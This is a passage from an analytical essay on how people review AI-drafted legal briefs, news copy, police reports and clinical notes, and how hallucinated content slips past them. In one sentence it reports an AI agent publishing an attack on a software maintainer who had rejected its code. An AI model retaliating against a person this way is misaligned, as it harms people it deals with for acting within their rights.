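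Aarons was responsible for checking the brief, and he admitted that he had verified neither the facts nor the law before signing it. According to NetForLawyers, the New Mexico Supreme Court discovered the false testimony itself and ordered him to explain. Aarons, who had practised for more than 40 years, said he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate. Justice C. Shannon Bacon replied that the problem was in the news every day.

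In September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It also struck out the briefs and appointed the public defender to start the appeal again. He had not told Sandoval about the fabrications or the proceedings they led to.

Looking up every citation, the obvious lesson of *Mata*, would not have exposed the invented witnesses, because databases of judgments don't contain trial testimony. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record. A lawyer who takes over a case on appeal may have no memory of the trial, and to that lawyer an invented officer looks as plausible as a real one. ChatGPT had the case materials, so the errors can't be explained by a model answering from its training alone.

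### Real decisions, false descriptions

Richard Rollo, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, knew far more about AI than Aarons did. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used it to help draft and condense a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that a junior lawyer and a paralegal were assigned to check the citations. Rollo then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

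The brief cited real cases but attributed to them some quotations and legal propositions that they did not contain. The opposing lawyers found the errors and told the court in January 2026. Rollo's side admitted the next day that it had used AI without verifying the citations, and he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. His side complained that the opponents should have raised the matter privately first.

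Vice Chancellor Lori Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate" and ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She spared the firm because it had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. By then Rollo had accepted full responsibility.

Three people handled this brief after the software had worked on it, and the errors still reached the court. Adding reviewers does not help much if each assumes that another has read the cases. It also matters what they check, because every case cited in this brief exists, and a search confirming that would not have caught the errors.

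The failed correction is perhaps more revealing than the original mistake, because by then Rollo's side knew which passages to look at. Other lawyers have done much the same:

- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill, and the lawyers' side faced penalties and fees of more than $110,000.
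- Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one containing more fake cases, as Techdirt reported in June 2026.
- An Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", in the words of a judge whom Scientific American quotes.

None of these lawyers could still claim not to know about the risk. It is hard to tell from outside whether they reread the text and missed the errors or never reread it, but even after being warned about a specific error, they did not check the rest.

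Some excuses were false. An assistant US attorney who had filed invented quotations and misstated holdings told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not mention AI. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's misconduct office found he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Explanations in court records are therefore weak evidence of how errors got into filings, because the people giving them want to avoid a penalty.

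The error may also harm the client. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal over a trust because of false citations that the lawyer admitted getting from AI, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations*. But the clients in Delaware still won their fee dispute, and Sandoval will get a new brief.

### When opponents and judges miss the errors

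Opposing lawyers have a motive to find mistakes in a legal filing, a safeguard that clinical notes lack. This safeguard worked in Delaware, but in a Mississippi contract case both sides filed false citations. Amir (2026) reports in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* that the judge removed lawyers from the case after learning that both sides had used AI. Lawyers who haven't read the cases in their own brief seem unlikely to read the ones in their opponent's, even when they have a motive to check them.

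Opponents may also lack the time to check citations. In Nevada County, California, a prosecutor cited eight cases in a brief, three of them invented, and blamed "scrivener's errors", according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. The public defender's office told the state Supreme Court that it had less than half the prosecutors' budget. In a petition quoted by the Daily Journal, the office said that neither it nor the trial judges could check every case in every filing.

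If a judge doesn't notice false text in a filing, it can become part of a ruling. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, then sign it. In March 2026 the chief justice of Georgia, Nels Peterson, said that an order denying a new trial in a murder case cited at least five cases that did not exist. At least five more citations did not support the statements attached to them. The trial judge had apparently copied the cases from the prosecutor's draft, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). The errors came to light only because the defendant appealed.

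In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a ruling in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because the trial judge had relied on two invented cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the appeals court fined her $2,500.

Two federal judges withdrew their own rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers found that his order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

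Wingate at first called his mistakes clerical. In October 2025, both judges explained themselves in letters to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help with the draft. Both said their offices had released the documents before the usual review.

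That explanation separates two failures that the detection rate *c* combines. A reviewer can read a draft and miss the error, as most of the physicians in Biro's simulation did, or can skip the review altogether, as Aarons did. In practice,

*c* = share of errors in drafts that someone reviews × share of those errors that the reviewer catches

If lawyers properly checked 70% of their AI drafts and caught 95% of the invented cases in them, *c* would be about 67%. Experiments measure only the catch rate, because they require every participant to do the review. In many of the court cases, the lawyers seem to have skipped the check, a problem that more careful reading would not fix.

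### Invented books and invented quotations

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the nonexistent books to real authors, crediting Isabel Allende, for example, with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. Other articles in the supplement quoted experts whom reporters could not trace.

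A freelance writer had produced the list for King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers. He said he had used AI and, unlike at other times, had not checked the results, and he offered no excuse. King Features said he had broken its AI policy and stopped working with him. The *Sun-Times* admitted that its own editors had not reviewed the supplement before publication. After readers spotted the fake titles, the paper removed the section from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for it.

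This case is closer to the Georgia orders than to *Mata*. A newspaper that buys finished pages expects the supplier to have checked them, just as a judge expects a lawyer who drafts an order to have checked it. An editor who had searched for a few of the titles would have found the problem in minutes.

In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* retracted an article because it attributed invented quotations to its subject, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. He pointed out the false quotations himself.

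In the retraction notice, the editor-in-chief said an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication a serious failure of the site's standards. The site already banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. The editor said a review of recent work had found no other cases. One of the two reporters took responsibility. He said he had been ill and had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with one AI tool, then turned to ChatGPT when that failed. By his account, he ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words.

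A reader who already knew the story might have found nothing wrong with the paraphrases, because they were about the right subject and came from a plausible speaker. Comparing them with the blog post would have exposed them at once. The reporter specialized in AI, but expertise did not prevent the error here or in Delaware.

Published corrections come mainly from outlets that care about their reputation, so a study based only on corrections could easily miss News-USA Today, a site that describes itself as accurate and independent. Over two months in 2026, the site quoted at least five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF exposed the fake experts in an article that Techdirt republished.

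In both the *Ars Technica* and EFF cases, the people who exposed the inventions knew the truth first-hand. The summer reading list likewise named authors with many devoted readers, who could tell that a title was wrong. If a remark by an unnamed shopper were invented, nobody would be in a position to deny it.

### Why case records give no error rate

The number of court cases doesn't show how often AI-drafted filings contain hallucinations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants draft with AI. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but 2,334 would be about 0.02% of ten million AI-drafted filings and about 23% of ten thousand.

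The number of recorded cases depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = AI-drafted filings × share with a residual error × share of those that a court notices and the database finds

The following invented figures show how the count can double while filings become more reliable.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted filings | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with a residual error | 4% | 2% |
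| Filings with a residual error | 400 | 400 |
| Share of these recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 80 |

There is evidence that both the use of AI in legal work and the search for its errors have increased. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students and others working as summer associates at firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin collects cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. Judges who have read about dozens of these cases are also more likely to look up a citation that seems odd.

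The recent fall in the count is just as hard to interpret. Better tools may be producing fewer invented cases, as Charlotin believes, or lawyers may be checking more. But judges may also have stopped writing about minor incidents now that they are common, and some invented cases may have been replaced by unnoticed misdescriptions of real ones.

To estimate how many filings involve AI, Stanford researchers examined 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. Complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of those examined in Santa Clara County in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Such estimates are fragile. The same article reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

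The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, in which the hallucinations show that someone had used AI. This is a firmer basis than detectors usually have, but people who file invented cases may edit less than other users, so the method could miss complaints that lawyers drafted with AI and then rewrote carefully. Even a perfect estimate of AI use would supply only the first term of the formula.

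Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Yin checked a known total of references, whereas errors usually enter a court record because a reader complained. A similar check of a random sample of court filings would give a rate for invented cases, but not for misdescribed ones, because someone would have to read the cases to find those errors.

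That difference also distorts the mix of errors in the records. Fabricated citations are the most common error in Social Science Space's analysis of cases up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Charlotin told Michigan Public (2025) that errors are harder to spot when the case name and citation are correct. If filings contained 100 invented cases and 400 misdescribed ones, and courts noticed 80% of the inventions but only 10% of the misdescriptions, the records would show 80 inventions and 40 misdescriptions. A lawyer reading them would worry more about inventions, even though misdescriptions were four times as common. The audit by Magesh and colleagues is a better guide to the mix for specialised legal tools because experts read the cited cases.

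Case records also leave out errors caught before filing or publication, such as an invented case that a lawyer finds in a draft and deletes. The records would therefore contain the same kinds of story whether lawyers caught half of such errors or 99% of them. They prove that false text can get past the person who signs it, a firm with trained staff, an opponent and a judge, but they don't show how often this happens.

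## Observation of daily use: police reports and clinical notes

Researchers have to observe the tools in daily use to learn what happens to drafts that never lead to a court order or a correction. Police departments and health systems have tried the software on real work and have learned a good deal about time and habits, but much less about accuracy. In policing, one reason is that the best-known product does not keep its drafts unless a department sets it to.

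### From body camera to report

That product is Draft One, made by the body-camera supplier Axon. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the audio uploads automatically when an officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft, after entering the type of incident, the severity of any charge, whether there was an arrest and how long the narrative should be. The software also suggests details to add, which the officer can type or dictate. A language model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person as the officer.

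Draft One uses the transcript, not the video, so it misses anything that nobody mentioned, such as a wound, a gesture or a bottle on the back seat. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see, repeat what people tell them in noisy places and translate anything said in another language. In Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026), Mike Collier, the assistant police chief of Portage, Michigan, argues that this habit makes reports more accurate. It does put more of the officer's observations on the recording, but they are still the officer's claims. If an officer calls out that a man is reaching into his jacket, a draft that repeats this will match the audio even if the man never moved.

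The ACLU of Oregon cites reports from customers that Axon's drafts get worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and background radio chatter. Some rival products analyse the video as well as the audio, which could fill some of the gaps but also gives the software another source to misinterpret.

### What the safeguards check

Axon instructs the model to leave a marked blank wherever a report needs a detail the model lacks, such as a suspect's height, and presents these blanks as protection against hallucination. The sample draft in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) has one blank for the safety advice given to a driver and another for anything that happened after the recording ended. Kalai and colleagues want to reward this behaviour, in which a model signals that it lacks an answer instead of guessing.

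It works only if the model detects the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University with three kinds of report-writing AI. According to the researchers' notes on one assault case, nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility. The notes gave no reason, but the AI draft included one, that the victim had refused to go.

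Axon offers several other safeguards, some of them optional.

| Safeguard | Setting | How a false sentence could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks that the officer must fill in or remove | Always on | The sentence has no blank in it |
| Absurd errors, planted for the officer to delete | Optional | The officer skims for absurdities |
| A minimum share of words changed, from 10% to 40% | Optional | The officer changes other words |
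| A signed statement that the officer has reviewed the report | Always on | The officer signs without reading closely |
| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On unless the department changes it | The department allows such drafts |

In one of Axon's sample errors, a spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. An officer has to look at the text to find this error, but doesn't have to check any facts. The Federation of American Scientists points out that these errors are unlike the ones AI tends to make, and that their effect needs testing. The word-change requirement is also easy to meet. In a 400-word draft, 10% is 40 words, and an officer could reach that by filling six blanks with seven words each, because Axon counts text that replaces a blank as a change. It also counts moved words.

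In the default statement, the officer declares that the report matches "my recollection" and offers to testify to its accuracy. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want an officer to say in court that the AI wrote the report. However, the officer usually reads the software's draft without first writing their own account, so the recollection may already include the draft's errors.

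Watching the video would help officers check the drafts, but by default a newly created user role in Axon's system lets them read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the footage, unless an administrator changes the setting. The EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times, as Axon told a Colorado department.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports containing hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. The memo gives no detection rate, and the officers had no training in editing AI text. The exercise is still the most direct evidence here of how police officers review drafts, and it gives little support to the assumption that a signature means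 someone has caught the errors.

### A frog in Heber City

In the winter of 2025–26, an AI-drafted report for police in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background during the incident, and the software included the film in its account. The officer caught the error before submitting the report, according to TechSpot, which identifies the tool as Draft One. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes an interview in which a Sergeant Keel said the department had learned the importance of correcting drafts.

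The speech recogniser may have transcribed the audio perfectly, since the film's dialogue was audible in the room. Axon assures customers that the narrative comes from the audio transcript, without creative embellishment, but this doesn't keep a cartoon's dialogue out of the report if the transcript includes it. Someone comparing the draft with the transcript might even find support for the mention of a frog.

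The frog was as easy to reject as the neon green sun in Nahar's experiment. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a threat or a mention of a gun, and the officer would have had to remember that nobody present had said it. The incident shows that background speech can enter a report, but how often this happens is unknown because nobody has published the number of drafts that Heber City's officers checked.

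### How much time the drafts save

The main argument for the software is that it saves time. In one survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Sergeant Robert Younger of Fort Collins, Colorado, told ASIS International that anything keeping officers from engaging with the public is a frustration. Axon advertises that its software halves writing time, and Collier says Draft One saves Portage hours that officers can spend in the community.

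Anchorage's police department tried Draft One for three months and dropped it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) recounts that the deputy chief had hoped the software would save significant time, but found that it did not. Reviewing the drafts used up time that the software had saved, and officers had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud.

In a 2024 University of South Carolina study, Ian Adams, who later ran the experiment with police supervisors, compared the times at which officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, started and filed their reports. Only some of the officers had access to Draft One. The study found that the software made no difference to writing time. In a 2025 follow-up, officers and supervisors said that both time and quality had improved. Both results could be right if editing feels easier than composing, though people can also misjudge how long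 a task takes.

Time saved is an ambiguous measure of success because the largest savings could come from the least careful reviews. If a report takes 30 minutes to write by hand, an officer who spends 28 minutes checking an AI draft against the video saves two minutes, while one who skims and signs it saves almost 30. Arizona's state police require troopers to check each draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, but playing the footage of a 40-minute stop takes 40 minutes. A department that enforced the rule strictly would struggle to achieve the 80% to 90% savings some vendors have claimed.

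Officers notice some errors. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, spent seven months testing Form One, a simpler Axon tool that fills in names, addresses and similar fields. Emails obtained by *Forbes* and quoted by Techdirt describe wrong names and number plates even when the recording was clear. One officer said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. The emails cover only errors that officers found, and number plates are unusually easy to check.

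### Prosecutors and an Arizona court

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept police narratives written with AI. Its memo to police describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The error may not have mattered to the case, but defence lawyers could use it to attack the signing officer's credibility in later trials.

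In September 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) described a small but growing number of departments in the state using AI software for police reports. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, wrote to local police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardise cases, and began working on a policy. Ron Wiles, who heads the state's association of police chiefs, called the software "possibly a decent idea" with many pitfalls, and said officers must still take the time to vet each report.

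In Arizona, doubts about authorship have affected two cases. In one, after an arrest on 29 October 2026, a trooper reported that a driver had been doing 100 miles an hour, smelled of alcohol and showed six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a note that the trooper had used Truleo, another AI tool. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he could not find probable cause and released the driver. The case can still go ahead, according to WOND's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*.

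The second case involved a Draft One report from the town of Gilbert about a family dispute. Fenzel found probable cause for the minor charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that county prosecutors have since circulated a draft disclosure for officers to use, which describes AI as purely an aid to grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. That description could be accurate when an officer has a chatbot tidy up finished text. It is hard to see how an officer could honestly sign it for a Draft One report, because Draft One chooses which parts of the transcript go into the narrative.

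The reporting on the two cases does not identify any false sentence that the AI added. The problem was that the court had only the finished report and could not see what the software had written.

### Drafts that disappear

When the EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the original draft was permanently lost once an officer pasted the text into another system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. In a response quoted in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon argued that police have always kept only the approved report, not the edits made along the way. It also said that an audit trail records every use of the software.

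The audit trail shows that an officer requested a draft and signed for it, but not which sentences the officer changed. The comparison with ordinary drafting is also weak, because officers write every draft of a conventional report themselves, while Draft One generates the first version of its reports. To find out how well officers check that version, a researcher needs the AI's original text.

| What a researcher compares | What the comparison gives |
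|---|---|
| Draft and recording | Errors in drafts, *h* |
| Draft and final report | What the officer changed, but not whether the changes were right |
| Final report and recording | Errors that remain, but not who introduced them |
| All three | The detection rate, *c* |

Axon has since changed its practice. The 2026 guide describes an option, planned for release in December 2025, that lets American departments keep the original draft to comply with new laws. The option is off by default, and the software still does not save the edited versions. Officers in Aurora, Colorado, typically paste the draft into a Word document and revise it there, a police spokesman told Westword. A researcher would therefore have to match Axon's stored draft with a final report in another system.

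The third comparison in the table can be made without the draft. Boulder's police department tried checking AI-assisted reports against video each month, and Oklahoma City's compared AI-assisted reports with ones that officers had written themselves. The Federation of American Scientists mentions both efforts but gives no error rate for either.

Axon has data that outsiders lack. It says in its *FAQ* (2025) that it compares drafts with submitted reports from participating agencies and uses a language model to summarise the changes. This comparison could reveal which errors officers often correct, but not errors that every officer misses, because nobody would have edited those sentences.

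### One false detail in a criminal case

Suppose a woman tells an officer that her brother "had a knife earlier", when he was cooking, but the AI draft has him holding a knife when the officer arrived. At the end of a shift, the officer fills in the blanks in the draft and signs it. The supervisor was not there and has no reason to doubt the sentence about the knife.

The sentence about the knife could then affect each stage at which, as Ferguson explains, lawyers and judges rely on the report. It could raise the charge from disorderly conduct to assault with a weapon, and it would count against the brother when a judge considers probable cause and release. If he cannot pay bail, he will have to negotiate from jail and may plead guilty in exchange for a lesser charge and a quick release before anyone has compared the report with the video. Ferguson is most concerned about misdemeanours and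 low-level felonies, which usually get little further investigation or attention from a grand jury.

In the Gilbert case, police arrested a woman for aggravated assault after relatives said she had held a knife in front of someone's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for that charge, and the court order noted that the narrative recorded no specific threats or movement towards the alleged victim. One false sentence saying that she had stepped forward might have changed the result.

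The brother's story is still an argument about risk. The public reports described here include errors involving a frog, an absent officer and some wrong number plates, but no case in which a court jailed or convicted someone because of a sentence that AI invented. The lack of such cases is only mildly reassuring, since without the original draft an invented sentence looks like an officer's mistake or lie. Officers made mistakes and lied before AI existed, and a draft based on a recording could avoid some errors of memory. It is not known whether AI-assisted reports contain more false statements than conventional ones, since the supervisors in Adams's experiment could not check the facts.

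### Two scribes and 238 physicians

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a larger field trial in medicine, in which researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Physicians given DAX used it in 33.5% of their 24,696 visits, and those given Nabla used it in 29.5% of their 23,653.

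Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group. If all of that saving came from visits in which physicians used the scribe, their writing time in those visits fell by roughly a third. The 1.7% fall with DAX could easily have been due to chance. Survey scores suggested less burnout and a lighter workload with either product, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

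The trial measured accuracy only by asking physicians how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, so a physician who never read the drafts would have had none to report. On a five-point scale, the average ratings were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which the researchers summarise as "occasionally".

The researchers recorded one mild adverse event in a trial where physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. If potentially serious errors were as common as in Taylor's study at the University of California, Davis (5.3% of drafts), about 800 of the trial's drafts would have contained one. The physicians may have corrected nearly all of them, but a false diabetes diagnosis might also stay in a file for years without causing harm, or cause harm that nobody traces back to the note. A two-month trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

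### Edits as a sign of reading

Physicians at Davis left about 143 of the 960 drafts in Taylor's editing data unedited. If those drafts were as likely as any others to contain a potentially serious error, about eight of them put one into a patient's record. The number would be zero if the physicians had read every draft and left only the error-free ones unedited, but the editing log would be the same in either case.

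*Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by an analyst at a medical billing company, recommends following Davis in tracking the share of notes that physicians edit. If a physician stops editing altogether, that should count as a warning sign rather than a gain in productivity.

Editing rates are best compared between colleagues. If one physician's edits fall to zero while others using the same scribe still change about 9% of the words, better software is an unlikely explanation, and someone should check a few of that physician's notes. If everyone's edits fall together, the software may have improved, the physicians may have grown complacent, or the drafts may match the house style more closely. Axon, for example, is building a feature that learns each police agency's style so that drafts need fewer edits, which would lower the editing rate without making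 the drafts more accurate.

A required minimum of edits, like the one Axon offers, makes the editing rate a less useful warning sign, because officers who would have changed nothing now have to change something.

Field studies have one clear advantage over experiments because they show how people behave at work, when they have real patients and cases to worry about. No simulation would have revealed that physicians given an AI scribe leave it off in two visits out of three, or that Anchorage's police officers would find reviewing drafts too slow to be worthwhile.

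Police departments store body-camera footage as evidence but have often lost the AI draft, while hospitals can log every edit but may delete the recording soon after sign-off. A police department that turned on draft retention could compare the footage, the draft and the final report for a sample of cases. It could also test whether officers leave drafts unchanged because they are accurate or because they haven't read them. To do this, it could replace the squirrels that Axon's software inserts into drafts with realistic errors, such as a wrong street or an extra witness, and count how many officers removed them before the software blocked submission.

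## Trials of warnings, source links and sign-off rules

A police department could plant realistic errors to measure how many its officers miss. Software makers, researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to reduce that number. Warnings and signatures are mainly meant to raise the detection rate *c* by making people check, while source links and highlighting are meant to help them find the error when they do.

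### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex mathematics. The students then used it for both tasks. According to Scientific American, the warning made them significantly more likely to check the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics, which few did.

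Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that other pressures and trust in the tool had "overridden" the warning. If both tasks had a time limit, time pressure alone can't explain the difference between the tasks.

The result for summaries is mildly encouraging for medicine, because an ambient scribe's note also summarizes a source. But the magazine gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Also, the study recorded only whether students checked the source, and those who did could still have missed an error.

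General warnings have a weaker record. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its advice on diagnoses. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance*, a 2025 experiment with 208 Korean adults, found that a warning about hallucination made people less likely to accept false statements from AI. The warning in Nahar's 2024 experiment also helped a little. The medical students may have paid less attention to the warning because they were trying to reach a diagnosis, whereas Nahar's participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer.

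Many people also know, without a general warning, that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking the output said they did so at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other websites. People can detect an invented court case this way, but they cannot check what a patient said in a consultation, because no website records it. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results, though the survey did not test whether such advice works.

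Correcting a particular falsehood works better than discrediting AI in advance. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a study by Spearing and colleagues of 1,223 participants, in which discrediting AI beforehand did little to weaken the influence of a misleading article. Some participants received other remedies. A disclaimer had no effect, debunking reduced the article's influence, and only the combination of warning and debunking removed it entirely. But people can debunk a statement only if they know it is false, and a reviewer who already knows that does not need the debunking.

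In an experiment at the Wharton business school, participants learned after each item whether they had been right and earned cash for correct answers. Scientific American reports that both measures made people defer less to faulty AI, though neither eliminated the problem. A hospital could give similar feedback by telling doctors which planted errors they had missed.

### Showing the source or explaining the answer

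Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people check AI output. They used a language model to fill in tables about three news articles on threatened animals, with entries such as the study's location and main finding. They replaced some entries with plausible false ones, so about 30% of those shown were wrong. For example, they changed the location of a study of Scottish birds to Alberta, Canada.

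The researchers recruited 162 members of the public and asked each to judge 15 entries. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry's wording, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of the entry.

| Help provided | Seconds per entry | Judged correctly | Accepted as right | Wrong entries caught (estimate) | Right entries accepted (estimate) |
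|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 98% |

The estimates in the last two columns follow from the averages. If people accept a share *a* of the right entries and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

accepted = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

judged correctly = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

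With both totals known, one can solve for *a* and *b*. The detection rate is 1 − *b*.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly made people worse at catching errors. This effect was hard to see in overall accuracy because most entries were right, and people who read explanations accepted nearly all of the correct entries.

Showing people passages instead of the full article saved more than a quarter of the time without a measurable loss of accuracy. People who saw passages may have caught slightly more errors, but they also rejected more correct entries, perhaps because three paragraphs were not always enough to check an entry and they could not open the rest of the article. For entries that were lists or summaries, accuracy was highest with the full article, although its advantage over passages was not statistically significant.

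Irons and colleagues suggest that the passages left readers to decide for themselves, while the explanations gave them a recommendation. A simpler reason for the poor result is that the researchers had instructed the model to justify every entry, even the false ones, although it sometimes pointed out the error instead. But participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a one-sided explanation presented as an independent check. A checker that wasn't instructed to justify false entries could do better, and Irons and colleagues cite promising results from explanations that give the case for and against a claim.

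In research that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions.

Even with the faster method, at 33 seconds per claim, checking a note with 40 claims would take 22 minutes. The emergency physicians in Song's study typically finished editing a draft in 32 seconds. A doctor who was at the consultation would need less time than someone checking claims against an unfamiliar article, but checking every claim would probably still be impractical. At the same speed, checking only six claims about allergies, medicines and examination findings would take a little over three minutes.

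A link from each sentence of a clinical note to the recording would work much like the passages. No published trial appears to have tested whether such links help doctors catch errors. Their value would depend partly on whether they lead to the transcript or the audio. If the speech recogniser transcribed a dose wrongly, the transcript will seem to confirm the error, but a doctor who follows a link to the audio can hear the correct dose. A link can also be misgrounded, as in the telephone example.

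Source links do little to help people catch omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence in the draft to link from. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people checked faster when shown passages from the source, but missed more of the key information than when they searched the full text.

### Highlighting and stated doubt

Software can also direct attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that highlighting words in which the model has low confidence has changed how people use its answers. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered users' trust in the AI and made them more accurate. Another study in Blanchard's review found that matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's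 accuracy.

These methods rely on the model's uncertainty, so a highlighter that uses them will not mark a fabricated statement generated with low uncertainty. Readers may then assume the unmarked sentence is reliable, much as Skitka's students missed events that their automated aid did not flag.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 errors without highlighting. A tool then highlights 30 of the 100, and reviewers catch 80% of those, or 24. If they still catch 40% of the other 70, they find another 28, for a total of 52. But if they check the unmarked text less carefully and catch only 20% of its errors, they find 14, for a total of 38, which is fewer than the 40 they caught without highlighting.

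These figures are invented, and Blanchard's review gives no separate detection rates for marked and unmarked errors. Reporting only the overall detection rate could hide a drop in detection of unmarked errors, while reporting only the rate for marked errors would make almost any highlighter look effective.

Hedged wording can also mislead later readers of a formal record. "Possibly allergic to penicillin" helps the doctor reviewing the draft, but if it stays in the signed note, the next doctor may think the patient was unsure. A mark in the margin that disappears once the reviewing doctor has settled the question avoids this.

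### Making people think before they accept

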